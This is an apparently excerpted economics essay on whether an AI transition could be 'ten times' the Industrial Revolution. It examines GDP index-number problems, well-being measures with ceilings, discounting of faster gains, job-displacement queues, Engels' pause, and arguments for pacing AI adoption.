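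Garfinkel was criticizing Kremer's smooth curve, not Hanson's jumps. But Hanson's doubling time of 909 years for the farming era relies on DeLong's data, which used the same population estimates as Kremer, so it is no more reliable. In the discussion under Garfinkel's essay, one critic agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use, but still preferred the smooth curve. The critic argued that three separate growth modes need more assumptions and fit the well-documented centuries since 1500 badly.

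In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky considered what would follow if Garfinkel were right. He argued that the modern period is clearly much shorter and faster than what came before, whether growth accelerated smoothly or jumped. If it jumped once, it could jump again, and Hanson's version also leads to a dramatic acceleration this century. Karnofsky granted that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern and that his case would be somewhat weaker without the long acceleration. He relied more on the growth models, which predict explosive growth if AI can replace workers, regardless of how growth behaved around 10,000 BC.

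That is a reasonable defence of the possibility of another jump, but it gives little support for any particular size or date. If Garfinkel is right, historians have reasonably good data on only one jump, the Industrial Revolution, which took well over a century.

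## Can GDP or any other yardstick compare the two transformations?

GDP can compare the two transformations, but the result depends heavily on which year's prices the statisticians use. If a technology makes some goods a thousand times cheaper, the same production figures can show an economy growing elevenfold or by 1%. Among the alternatives, life expectancy and the poverty rate have too little room left to improve by ten times as much as they already have. The measures that do have room give very different multiples.

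### Food and computing

Statisticians must price tonnes of wheat and hours of computing before they can add them together. To exclude inflation when comparing two years, they value both years' output at the same prices, taken from either the earlier or the later year.

Suppose an economy makes 99 units of food and 1 unit of computing, and each unit costs $1. Later it still makes 99 units of food, but it makes 1,000 units of computing, and the price of computing has fallen to a tenth of a cent per unit.

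| Prices used | Output at the start | Output at the end | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prices | $100 | $1,099 | about elevenfold |
| New prices | $99.001 | $100 | 1% |

Both calculations are correct. At the old prices, the 1,000 units of computing are worth ten times as much as all the food. At the new prices, they are worth $1 in total, so a thousandfold increase in computing adds little to total output. Economists call this dependence on the choice of prices the index-number problem.

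It arises because output rose most for the good whose price fell most. People normally buy more of things that get cheaper, so measured growth is usually faster at old prices than at new ones.

Many statistical offices now use chaining to avoid choosing one year's prices for the whole period. They calculate growth from each year to the next using prices from around those two years, and multiply the yearly results together. The United States uses the geometric mean of growth at the earlier year's prices and growth at the later year's. If people always spend 1% of their income on computing, while computing output doubles and its price halves every year, each doubling adds only about 0.75% to GDP by this method. Over ten years, that compounds to about 8%.

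The compromise is therefore much closer to the new-price figure than to the old-price one. It also depends on how the change is spread over time. Spreading it over a century instead of a decade makes little difference (about 7% against 8%), so chaining doesn't automatically make a faster transition look bigger. But if the whole thousandfold change happened in a single year, the same formula would show output more than tripling, so chaining can give badly wrong results when prices collapse between one year's statistics and the next.

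The disagreement grows with the size of the change. In the next table, the price of computing falls in proportion to the rise in output, and the chained figures assume this happens gradually.

| Rise in computing output | Growth at old prices | Chained growth | Growth at new prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 9% | 2% | 0.9% |
| 1,000-fold | about 11-fold | 7% | 1% |
| 1,000,000-fold | about 10,000-fold | 15% | 1% |

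The choice among the three methods matters little for a tenfold improvement in a small industry, but it determines nearly the whole answer for a millionfold improvement.

### Machinery in America and the Soviet Union

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron ran into this problem in 1951, while trying to measure Soviet machinery production in dollars. He first tested the method on American machinery. Between 1899 and 1939, American output rose about fifteenfold (7.1% a year) at 1899 prices but only doubled (1.7% a year) at 1939 prices, according to *A Critique of CIA Estimates of Soviet Performance from the Gerschenkron Perspective* (Dikhanov, 1999).

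The gain was 1,442% on the first calculation and 98% on the second, so changing the price year changed the result by a factor of almost fifteen, which is more than Hassabis's "ten times".

The Soviet figures varied in the same way. Harrison (2000), in *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955*, collects Western economists' estimates of how much output grew between 1927/28 and 1937:

| Prices used | Civilian machinery | National income |
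|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 17.9-fold | 2.75-fold |
| 1937 | 8.9-fold | 1.62-fold |
| 1950 | – | 1.60-fold |
| 1955 | 5.5-fold | – |

The estimates for national income differ less because national income includes food, housing and other things that changed more slowly than machinery. Even so, Soviet income grew by 175% in the first row and 62% in the second, and both estimates are Abram Bergson's.

Gerschenkron thought it meaningless to average such different figures, because that would only disguise the disagreement. Most statisticians have since decided they need a single number, and a chained average is probably the best available. But different ways of averaging give different results. For Soviet machinery from 1928 to 1955, Harrison gets a 33-fold rise by averaging the results at 1928 and 1955 prices, and a 43-fold rise by also using 1937 prices as a link in between.

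Computers made the problem worse. Dikhanov calculates that from 1959 to 1987, American businesses' inflation-adjusted spending on equipment grew 26.1% a year when measured at 1959 prices, but 4.7% a year at 1987 prices. Over those 28 years, the first rate multiplies spending by about 660 and the second by less than four. By the late 1990s, the US statistical office had stopped using fixed-year prices.

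### The price of light

Old prices are also a problem because many goods didn't exist in the old year. In theory, economists should value such a good at the lowest price at which nobody would have bought it, but no one can observe that price. Soviet planners used the price from when factories first made the product, which was usually high, and this tended to exaggerate growth. Western statisticians more often treat a new product as a replacement for an old one. According to Harrison, this misses much of the improvement and understates growth.

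Light is a useful exception because people have always wanted it, whatever they burned to get it. The economist William Nordhaus measured its price directly, in hours of work per lumen-hour (a candle gives off about 13 lumens). According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he did this to question how governments measure inflation. An index that follows the price of candles, and later of electricity, doesn't show how much more light people get for their money.

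Nordhaus estimated that people in the Stone Age worked 58 hours, mostly gathering wood, for 1,000 lumen-hours of light. By 1800 the same amount of light took about five hours of work, according to HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now*. Lamps then improved much faster, from about 0.25 lumens per watt for early town gas to 68 for the compact fluorescent bulbs of 1992.

*Seven centuries of energy services*, a study of British lighting, found that between 1800 and 2000 the price of light fell to less than a three-thousandth of its earlier level, and the amount of light the average person used rose 6,500-fold. GDP per person rose 15-fold over the same period.

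Suppose the average Briton in 1800 spent 1% of their income on light. At 1800 prices, the amount of light a person uses today would cost 6,500 times as much, or 65 times that Briton's income. Light alone would be worth more than four times modern GDP per person as the official series measures it. At the prices of 2000, the same amount of light is worth about 2% of an income in 1800.

Neither figure is a good measure of how much better off people are. Nobody in 1800 would have paid 65 years' income for a year of modern lighting, because the first few lumen-hours let a family see after dark, while the last few thousand light an empty corridor. Calculating with old prices treats every lumen-hour as if it were worth as much as the first few, and using new prices treats them all as if they were worth as little as the last.

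### Does GDP miss technological revolutions?

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021) that GDP is close to useless for judging such changes. He listed a laptop, streamed music, noise-cancelling earphones, a smartphone and an internet connection, and guessed that an equivalent of any one of them would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's yearly income in 1960. If so, those five things alone should have raised GDP by a factor of hundreds, but American GDP has grown only about sixfold since then.

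They would have, at 1960 prices. At recent prices, all the transistors that existed in 1960 are worth almost nothing, and 1960 GDP consists mainly of things that are still expensive, such as housing. Wentworth concluded that GDP growth mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. He made the same point in *Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth* (2024), where output grows by several orders of magnitude at 1984 prices, but electronics contribute almost nothing for decades at 2024 prices.

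If he is right, the smoothness of past GDP growth is no evidence that AI will arrive smoothly. GDP could also keep rising steadily after an enormous jump in AI, because whatever remained expensive would dominate the figures. Hassabis's forecast could then come true without showing up in the national accounts.

The official American figures use chaining, which makes some difference over long periods because it counts a revolution as it happens, in proportion to what people spend on its products at the time. In the food-and-computing example, chained growth is about seven times the growth measured at new prices. Wentworth acknowledged that the official figures are chained, but thought this made little difference over long periods.

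There is also a good argument that this smaller weight is the right one. A commenter under Wentworth's post set it out with a formula. For a small change in what people consume:

gain in welfare, measured in units of one good = p₁ × Δq₁ + p₂ × Δq₂ + …

Here p is the current price of each good, measured in units of the first good, and Δq is the change in its quantity. People keep buying a good until one more unit is worth only its price to them, so the price shows how much they value a little more of it. The right-hand side is the growth of real GDP. So over a short period, GDP growth measures how much better off people become, at least for things they buy.

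The commenter's example was wine made in 2058. Its cost is infinite today and will be quite low in 2058, a far bigger fall than the transistor's. Nobody would call that a revolution, because other wine will do nearly as well. The importance of a fall in cost depends on how much people value the cheaper good, which the size of the fall doesn't measure.

The argument is exact in one special case, where people always spend 1% of their income on computing, whatever its price. A thousandfold increase in computing is then worth the same to them as 7% more of everything, which is also the increase calculated by gradual chaining. If they valued computing enough to spend a growing share of their income on it, GDP would rise faster too.

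But the formula holds only for small steps. Another commenter, maximkazhenkov, imagined a pill that gives people 30 more years of healthy life. If the pill starts out expensive and slowly gets cheaper, it raises GDP a lot, because people buy more and more of it while its price is still high. If it sells for almost nothing from the start, it adds little to GDP, and measured output might even fall because the pill would put much of the health-care industry out of business. A faster transition could therefore raise GDP less than a slow one that brought the same benefits.

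Free services are a permanent case of this, because their price is zero every year and so old prices, new prices and chaining all give them no weight. Suppose a search engine earns $5 a month in advertising from someone who would pay $50 rather than lose it. That $50 is consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to people and what they pay for it, and none of it is in GDP. Economists never intended GDP to include it. Estimating it is hard even for one product, and a third commenter mentioned that the economist Amil Petrin wrote a whole paper in 2002 estimating it for the minivan.

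GDP does measure market output reasonably consistently, and that output is still worth knowing because wages, taxes and debts all depend on it. A GDP comparison of AI with the Industrial Revolution should use the same method for both, since using a chained figure for one and an old-price figure for the other could produce almost any multiple.

Wentworth's worry also applies more to some futures than to others, because the index-number problem comes from uneven progress. If food output had risen elevenfold along with the thousandfold rise in computing, growth would be at least elevenfold at either set of prices. The world without scarcity that Hassabis describes should therefore be easy to see in GDP, but a world where AI makes thinking almost free while houses and surgery stay expensive might not show up as clearly.

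### Six measures since 1000 BC

Luke Muehlhauser tried to measure the Industrial Revolution without relying on GDP alone, in a project that grew out of research for Open Philanthropy. He looked for aspects of well-being on which historians had estimates going back about three thousand years. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* he settled on six measures:

- life expectancy at birth
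- GDP per person
- the share of people in extreme poverty
- the energy each person uses, including food and fuel
- military capacity, as a stand-in for technology in general
- the share of people living in a democracy

All six improve sharply from soon after 1800, and earlier fluctuations look tiny by comparison. World life expectancy may have varied by about 5 years before industrialisation, then rose by about 36 years by 2000. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed almost 10% of the world's population, yet it had no lasting effect on these measures.

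This is strong evidence that the transformation was broad, although the measures overlap, since people in richer societies tend to use more energy and live longer. Muehlhauser also assumed that the Industrial Revolution caused all the changes up to 2000, which he admitted could well be wrong.

Happiness is missing because nobody surveyed it until recently. In a companion post, *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory*, he wrote that he wasn't sure happiness had improved as dramatically as the other measures, though it is arguably the most important part of well-being. He also wanted to include slavery but couldn't find usable figures, and he suspected slavery would not have followed the same curve before about 1900.

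### Measures with a ceiling

Half of these measures can't change by ten times as much as they already have. If life expectancy rose by about 40 years, ten times that is 400 years. Such a rise is logically possible because statisticians calculate life expectancy from current death rates. It could reach 470 years within a decade if everyone's risk of dying fell to about 0.2% a year and stayed there for life. That is roughly the risk for an American in their thirties, so medicine would have to abolish ageing. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to American life expectancy, and 400 years is about 140 times that.

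A share of a population can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. In 1820, 90% of humanity lived in extreme poverty, and HumanProgress puts the figure at under 10% today. A fall ten times as large would be more than 800 percentage points, but fewer than 10 points are left. The share of people living in a democracy rose from 0.87% in 1816 to 56% in 2015, so it can't double again.

The same goes for workers leaving farming, which many economists regard as the essence of industrialisation. If farming's share of workers falls from 40% to 20%, a fall ten times as large would be 200 percentage points, which is impossible. In Britain only about 1% of workers still farm, so AI could move very few more people out of farming, however much it transformed other jobs.

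We could try to get round the ceiling by measuring proportional change. About 43% of children died before the age of five in 1800, and less than 4% do now, so the risk has fallen by a factor of about 11. If it fell by that factor ten more times, about one child in 500 billion would die before five, and 500 billion is several times the number of people who have ever lived. We can calculate such a change, but the last nine of these falls together would save far fewer children than the first, and the last few would save hardly anyone.

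Inverting a share also removes its upper limit of 100%. If the share of workers who farm falls from 40% to 1%, the number of workers per farmer rises from 2.5 to 100. The same change can be described as a fall of 39 percentage points or a 40-fold rise. Only the second measure leaves room for a change ten times as large, and it goes to infinity as the share of farmers falls to zero.

Change can continue after a measure of it has reached its ceiling. Literacy was a good yardstick for the 19th century because most people couldn't read. To track an AI transition, we would probably need measures that start near zero today, such as the share of scientific research that machines do unaided, but these couldn't be compared with anything in the Industrial Revolution.

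### Energy, weapons and welfare

Energy use has no such ceiling, doesn't depend on prices, and has a true zero, so a tenfold rise is meaningful. But people want what energy does for them, and better technology often provides that with less energy. The fluorescent bulbs of 1992 gave about 270 times as much light per watt as early town gas, so counting energy alone would miss most of the improvement in lighting. An energy measure would also miss a new drug or a mathematical proof, while counting a wasteful data centre as progress.

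Muehlhauser chose military capacity as a measure of well-being because a society that can send bombs across the world in hours can send people and goods just as fast, and because historians have recorded wars so thoroughly. The scores come from the historian Ian Morris and are only as good as his judgment of how many ancient armies equal a modern one. This measure also has no upper limit, but a tenfold rise in military capacity would not clearly make people better off.

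Some economists combine several aspects of life into one number. In 2016, Charles Jones and Peter Klenow proposed a well-known version that covers consumption, leisure, inequality and life expectancy. They ask how much consumption in one society would have to change to make life as a random member of it exactly as attractive as life as a random member of another. The answer is a multiple of consumption, so it can rise tenfold or a hundredfold even though some of its components can't.

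This measure requires deciding what a year of life is worth, which is difficult. If consumption rises tenfold, welfare rises 20-fold if people value the longer lives that come with it as much as a further doubling of consumption, or 40-fold if they value them as much as a further quadrupling. Economists can estimate this value from modern choices, such as the extra pay people demand for dangerous work, but they have much less evidence for a Lancashire weaver in 1790. The measure also uses inflation-adjusted consumption, so it has the same index-number problem.

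### What counts as "transformative"?

Researchers who study the future of AI have mostly used categories rather than multiples. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) lists this and three other definitions and finds all of them ambiguous, noting that it's unclear what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean in practice.

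They propose three levels. Narrowly transformative AI permanently changes one area of life, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI changes most areas of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI does this on such a scale that measures of human progress and well-being change radically. They say this has happened only in the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

All three levels require a change that is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources available. Hassabis's multiplication counts only size and speed, so the fall in British output in April 2020 scored higher than his AI transition. That fall reversed, so it wouldn't qualify for any of the three levels.

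Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also describe how "extreme" a change is as its magnitude relative to the time period. This resembles Hassabis's size divided by duration, but they treat it as a matter of degree and attach no number to it. Their levels are ordinal, like the hardness scale for minerals. A change the size of one Industrial Revolution and a change the size of ten both belong in the top level, so the framework can support the claim that AI will be in the same class as the Industrial Revolution, but not the claim that it will be ten times the size.

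This limit seems sensible given how poor the data are. But it leaves out a distinction governments would care about, since they would need to prepare very differently for one Industrial Revolution than for ten.

### Do the yardsticks agree?

We can test a yardstick on the past by measuring how many times as much change the 20th century brought as the 19th. The two centuries were equally long, so the comparison doesn't need to account for speed. In the table, the absolute multiple compares the amounts gained in each century, and the proportional multiple compares the number of doublings.

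| Measure | 1800 | 1900 | 2000 | Absolute multiple | Proportional multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World GDP per person (1990 dollars) | about 200 | 679 | 6,539 | 12 | 1.9 |
| Energy per person in the West (kilocalories a day) | 38,000 | 92,000 | 230,000 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Western military capacity (Morris's score) | 0.5 | 5 | 250 | 54 | 1.7 |
| World life expectancy (years) | about 28 | about 32 | about 66 | 8.5 | 5.4 |

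The multiples are illustrative calculations. The GDP figures come from Brad DeLong, as Muehlhauser reports them, the energy and military figures come from Morris, and the life expectancies are rounded estimates. DeLong's figure for 1800 is low partly because he allowed for new goods that ordinary price indices miss. His series rises about 33-fold over the two centuries, while Angus Maddison's rises about 11-fold from 1820 to 2008.

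All four measures rose in both centuries, and each rose by more in the 20th than in the 19th. The absolute increase in the 20th century was between 2.6 and 54 times as large as in the 19th, depending on the measure. For life expectancy the ratio is 8.5, but it would be about 6 if people in 1800 lived 26 years on average, and 17 if they lived 30.

The proportional multiples are much closer together, and three of the four lie between 1 and 2. This is a point in favour of counting doublings when comparing transformations. But counted that way, ten times the Industrial Revolution would mean a thousandfold rise in income, which hardly anyone would defend as a forecast for a single decade.

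In 2000, someone could have used income or life expectancy to defend the claim that the 20th century had been ten times as big as the 19th. Energy would have given a multiple of about three, and weapons about fifty. That person would have been comparing two finished centuries, whereas Hassabis has given a multiple for a change that hasn't happened yet and hasn't said which of these measures he would use.

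## Does a change that comes ten times faster do ten times as much good or harm?

By economists' usual methods, getting the same benefits ten times faster makes them less than ten times as valuable. At discount rates of 1% to 5%, a permanent gain that builds up over ten years is worth about 1.5 to 4 times as much as one that builds up over a hundred. The added harm depends on how quickly people can adjust. A tenfold speed-up might add none, or it might leave a fifth of the workforce without jobs.

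The calculations here are illustrations, except where they come from a named source.

### The value of an earlier gain

Suppose a transformation eventually adds G to an economy's annual output. The gain builds up evenly over T years and then lasts forever. Economists would compare a fast and a slow version by their present value, which gives later gains less weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, £100 received next year is worth about £97 today, and £100 received in a century is worth about £5.

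With a discount rate of r, the present value of the whole stream is:

G × (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ (r²T)

The table expresses this value in years' worth of the full gain, G.

| Discount rate | Gain takes 100 years | Gain takes 10 years | Effect of ten times the speed | Effect of ten times the speed and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63 | 95 | 1.5 times | 15 times |
| 3% | 10.6 | 28.8 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
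| 5% | 4.0 | 15.7 | 4.0 times | 40 times |
| 10% | 1.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 times | 63 times |

At a 3% discount rate, a change ten times the size of the Industrial Revolution that took a tenth of the time would be worth about 27 times as much, even though it would bring a hundred times as much change per year.

Speed adds so little because most of the benefit comes after the transition is over. At a 3% discount rate, a gain that arrived in full on the first day would be worth 33.3 years of G, and one that arrived over a ten-year transition would be worth 28.8. Another tenfold speed-up, from ten years to one, would raise the value by only 14%.

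The effect of speed approaches a factor of ten only as the discount rate grows without limit, because someone that impatient cares only about the first few years, when the fast gain is exactly ten times the slow one. Someone with ten years to live would also see ten times as much extra output from the fast change as from the slow one, even without discounting. Over 40 years the ratio would be 4.4, and over a century it would be 1.9.

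The table assumes that the gain stops growing once the transition is complete. If the gain also grew 2% a year with the economy, we would subtract 2 percentage points from the discount rate. At a discount rate of 3%, the fast version would then be worth 1.5 times as much as the slow one, instead of 2.7 times, but the difference between them would rise from 18 to about 32 years of G.

Extra income also matters less to people who already have a lot. Economists often assume that every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare. Suppose the Industrial Revolution doubled income in a century and AI multiplies it by 11 in a decade, which is the absolute reading. At a 3% discount rate, the AI transition would be worth about nine times as much as the Industrial Revolution. On the proportional reading, AI brings ten doublings, and if they come at an even pace, the transition would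 again be worth 27 times as much.

### A queue for new jobs

The harm from lost jobs depends on how fast the jobs disappear and how fast people can move into new kinds of work. Suppose AI eliminates 30% of jobs at a steady rate over the transition, and 1% of the workforce can move into new work each year.

If the change took a century, 0.3% of the workforce would lose their jobs each year, and all of them would find new work straight away. If it took a decade, 3% would lose their jobs each year but only 1% would find new work, so the number left without work would grow by 2% of the workforce annually. By the end of the decade 20% of the workforce would be without work, and it would take 20 more years for all of them to find jobs.

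| Length of transition | Jobs lost per year | Peak backlog | Total work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.3% | none | none |
| 30 years | 1% | none | none |
| 20 years | 1.5% | 10% | 1.5 years |
| 10 years | 3% | 20% | 3 years |
| 5 years | 6% | 25% | 3.75 years |
| 1 year | 30% | 29% | 4.35 years |

The last column is in years of the whole workforce's labour, so a loss of 3 years is equivalent to everyone stopping work for three years.

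In this example, no single multiplier relates the speed of the transition to the harm it does. Cutting the transition from 100 years to 30 does no harm, while cutting it from 20 to 10 doubles the lost work. A further tenfold speed-up, from ten years to one, increases the loss by less than half, because most of the displaced workers are already waiting for work when the transition takes ten years.

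The ability to adjust matters as much as the speed of the change. If 3% of the workforce could move into new work each year, even the ten-year transition would leave no backlog. Makrehchi (2025) proposes a similar test in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*. By this test, AI resembles earlier technologies if labour markets, schools and laws adapt to it within years, and is more likely to be a break with the past if it overwhelms them within months.

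### Who can do the new work?

The 1% is invented, and the true rate depends partly on the technology. In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (2024), Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar compared how American workers responded to new manufacturing methods after 1900 and to information technology after 1980. They used census records of men aged 16 to 64 to estimate how much faster employment and wages grew in the occupations most exposed to each technology.

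After 1900, workers moved quickly into manufacturing occupations such as machinist and toolmaker. Relative employment in these occupations had risen sharply by 1920, and older and younger workers contributed about equally. After 1980, relative wages rose quickly in the occupations that used computers most, but relative employment didn't rise until after 2000. Older workers hardly moved into these jobs, so younger workers accounted for almost all of the growth.

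Adão and his co-authors attribute the difference to skills. A craftsman in 1900 could adapt his manual skills to a new machine, but few jobs in 1980 had taught anyone to program. Their model reproduces both transitions when they change only how easily existing workers can switch. This is good evidence that skills matter, although it comes from two episodes, and the Depression and the world wars also affected manufacturing. As a check, they also measured exposure by each industry's electricity use.

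If only new entrants can do the new work, the length of a career limits how fast a transition can go without lay-offs. Suppose people work for 40 years and their ages are evenly spread. Occupations that employ 30% of the workforce could disappear over 40 years without anyone losing a job, because the people in them would retire and young people would choose other work. If the same occupations disappeared over ten years, only a quarter of their workers would retire in that time. The rest, 22.5% of the workforce, would have to retrain or stop working.

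In a later summary of this research, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2025) say that adjustment to AI could be fast or slow. People may be able to use language models with the skills they already have, which would make adjustment faster than it was for computers. More advanced applications may need specialised skills, which the young would then have to supply. Both possibilities assume that AI creates work that needs people. The two historical episodes offer little guidance on a technology that could do both the old jobs and the new ones.

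### Workers who stop waiting

In the example above, everyone in the queue eventually finds a job. In reality, some people give up. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, models what happens when they leave the workforce for good.

In this model, AI eliminates the same share of jobs at any speed of adoption. Adoption follows an S-curve, and job losses peak halfway through:

peak job losses per year = share of jobs eliminated × speed of adoption ÷ 4

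Doubling the speed therefore doubles the peak. Displaced workers either retrain or give up, and more of them give up when the queue is growing or when wages in the remaining jobs are falling. Workers who retrain push those wages down, which discourages those still waiting.

In one comparison, about twice as many workers permanently leave the workforce in a fast transition as in a slow one (16.5% against 8.5%), and the rest are employed at the end. Yet wages end up higher after the fast transition, at 85% of their starting level instead of 80%, because fewer people compete for the remaining work. Wages alone would therefore make the fast transition look better.

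Levy Yeyati concludes that companies adopt AI faster than is best for society, because no company bears the harm from the longer queue it creates. That conclusion depends on assuming that permanent exit harms society much more than ordinary unemployment does. The basic model also leaves out new kinds of jobs and the wage gains from higher productivity, and he acknowledges that omitting the wage gains overstates the case for intervening. When he adds new jobs, the best speed of adoption is higher the faster those jobs appear.

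His historical example is Ford's Highland Park factory, which was reorganised around a moving assembly line in 1913–14. Output per worker tripled within eighteen months, annual staff turnover reached 370%, and Ford responded by more than doubling wages. The example shows how disruptive a fast reorganisation can be, but high turnover at one factory is a different problem from a shortage of jobs across the economy.

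*Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), a companion paper, assumes that older workers are more likely to give up and less likely to finish retraining. Under that assumption, fast adoption does more damage in an ageing country, even if its training programmes are as good as before.

### Engels' pause

A slow transition can hurt workers too. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) found that British output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose 90% and real wages rose 123%. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845.

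The gap was widest from 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew 0.63% a year and real wages did not grow. Allen estimates that labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late 18th century to about half by the mid-19th, while the profit share rose from 20% to over 40%.

Allen argues that new technology made machinery and factories more profitable. The rate of profit rose from about 10% to more than 20%, and owners invested part of their profits. Once they had built enough to make full use of the new technology, wages began to rise with productivity. Other historians blame the Napoleonic Wars, bad harvests and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen suggests that these may have been incidental, because a simple model without them reproduces both the pause in wage growth and the recovery, though that doesn't show they had no effect.

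The numbers are also disputed. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated the rise in output per worker as 39%, and noted that Allen's cost-of-living index gives a wage rise of 18%. Gregory Clark puts the wage rise at 46.5%, which would mean there was no pause, and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf put it at 35%. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their wage data, so the case for a pause does not depend on Allen's estimates alone.

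Crafts's main objection is that wages kept up with the value of what workers produced, even if they could buy little more food than before. This was possible because workers spent their wages on food and rent, while Britain increasingly produced cotton cloth and other exports that were getting cheaper. Measured against the prices of British output, wages rose 65% between 1780 and 1850, compared with 54% for output per worker. On this basis labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. Profits also took a larger share, at the expense of landowners.

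Workers' living standards improved slowly on either account. Real earnings rose only about 12% in the 50 years to 1820, and some workers did much worse than average. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) describes hand-loom weavers in Manchester who survived on collapsing wages by working 18 hours a day.

All this happened while technology was advancing slowly by modern standards, so slow change can still do harm. It's hard to say what a tenfold speed-up would have done. If Allen is right that wages couldn't rise until investment caught up, a tenfold speed-up in both technology and investment might have cut the 60-year pause to six. If only technology had sped up, the gap between output and wages could have been wider.

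Slower progress might have been even worse. Crafts calculates that population growth between 1770 and 1820 would have cut real wages by about 25% under pre-industrial conditions, but they actually rose a little.

### Going slowly in order to learn

Some economists argue for gradual adoption because nobody yet knows how dangerous AI is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models industries that can switch to a new technology that might turn out to be harmful, where some that have switched may be unable to go back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the safer the technology looks, so the best policy in the model is to start with few industries and add more as confidence grows.

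Faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Suppose an industry produces 100 a year with an old technology, which doesn't improve, and 120 with a new one. Each year there is a 0.6% chance of a disaster. After a disaster, the industry is stuck with the new technology, and the damage exceeds output by 20 a year. That excess grows as fast as the technology improves. The discount rate is 5%.

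- If the new technology improves 1% a year, getting stuck costs 2,500 in present value. Multiplying by 0.6% gives an expected loss of 15 a year, less than the gain of 20, so the industry should switch.
- If it improves 4% a year, getting stuck costs 4,000. The expected loss is 24 a year, more than the gain, so the industry should wait.

Fast improvement also makes a short delay matter less, since most of the benefit lies far in the future. The same effect lowered the value of speed when the gain kept growing. But a technology that improves quickly also becomes more useful sooner, so Acemoglu and Lensman's result applies only after a certain date. According to the later abstract of *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the damage must also be large for the result to hold.

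Two assumptions may make waiting look better than it is: that the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, and that society learns about the danger at the same rate either way. If some problems appear only when many people use AI, society would learn very little about them by waiting. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) build a model that includes both "learning by waiting" and "learning by doing".

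Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much a company can expand a technology in each period. The regulator bases the cap on how fast she would expand the technology if she ran it herself, and changes it as evidence comes in. A company that knows about a hidden danger can still go slower. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or exactly what it wants. However, they assume that she can calculate the ideal path and enforce the cap completely.

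A speed limit can also allow time for safety research and new laws. Levy Yeyati is less keen on limiting speed and recommends investing in retraining first, then letting adoption accelerate, because a country that can retrain more people can safely go faster. The two policies address different harms, since retraining helps a displaced clerk but does nothing about a dangerous technology that nobody can withdraw.

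### A century of events in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the decade after 1925. In this timeline, people walk on the moon in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and the first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

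If events had moved ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

If everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts, the same events would happen sooner. The danger, as with the job queue, comes from one thing speeding up more than another. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up but people and institutions mostly don't. They compare it to a century of normal technological progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

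A change that comes ten times faster isn't necessarily ten times as dangerous. Suppose a century contains ten crises, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6%, and it stays the same if the crises all happen within a decade and people handle them equally well. If haste doubles the risk in each crisis, the total nearly doubles, to 18.3%. A faster transition could even reduce risks that build up with each year the transition lasts, such as the risk of an accident while countries keep nuclear weapons on alert.

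MacAskill and Moorhouse think the next century's worth of technology could arrive in less than a decade. They estimated in 2025 that the research effort available from AI was growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort was growing less than 5%. They expected the fastest progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and slower progress where experiments are expensive or take a long time. They argue that society should prepare now because some decisions will come too quickly for trial and error, but they say they are not claiming that fast progress would be worse than progress at the usual speed.

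Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar forecast for medicine. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argues that most people underestimate both the benefits and the risks of AI. He predicts a "compressed 21st century", in which AI fits 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years (quoted in the 2024 blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*). This probably means a tenfold speed-up, though the ranges allow anything from five times (50 years in 10) to twenty times (100 years in 5).

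Amodei rejects the idea that social obstacles and a lack of real-world data would stop better-than-human AI from adding much. He still expects factors other than intelligence to limit its effect eventually. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter replied that nobody could confidently rule out ways around most of those bottlenecks.

MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast a century's progress in ten years, and Amodei forecasts much the same for a single field. Both forecasts multiply only the speed of change. Hassabis also multiplies its size by ten, so people and institutions would have ten times as much to absorb in the same decade.

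### What delay costs

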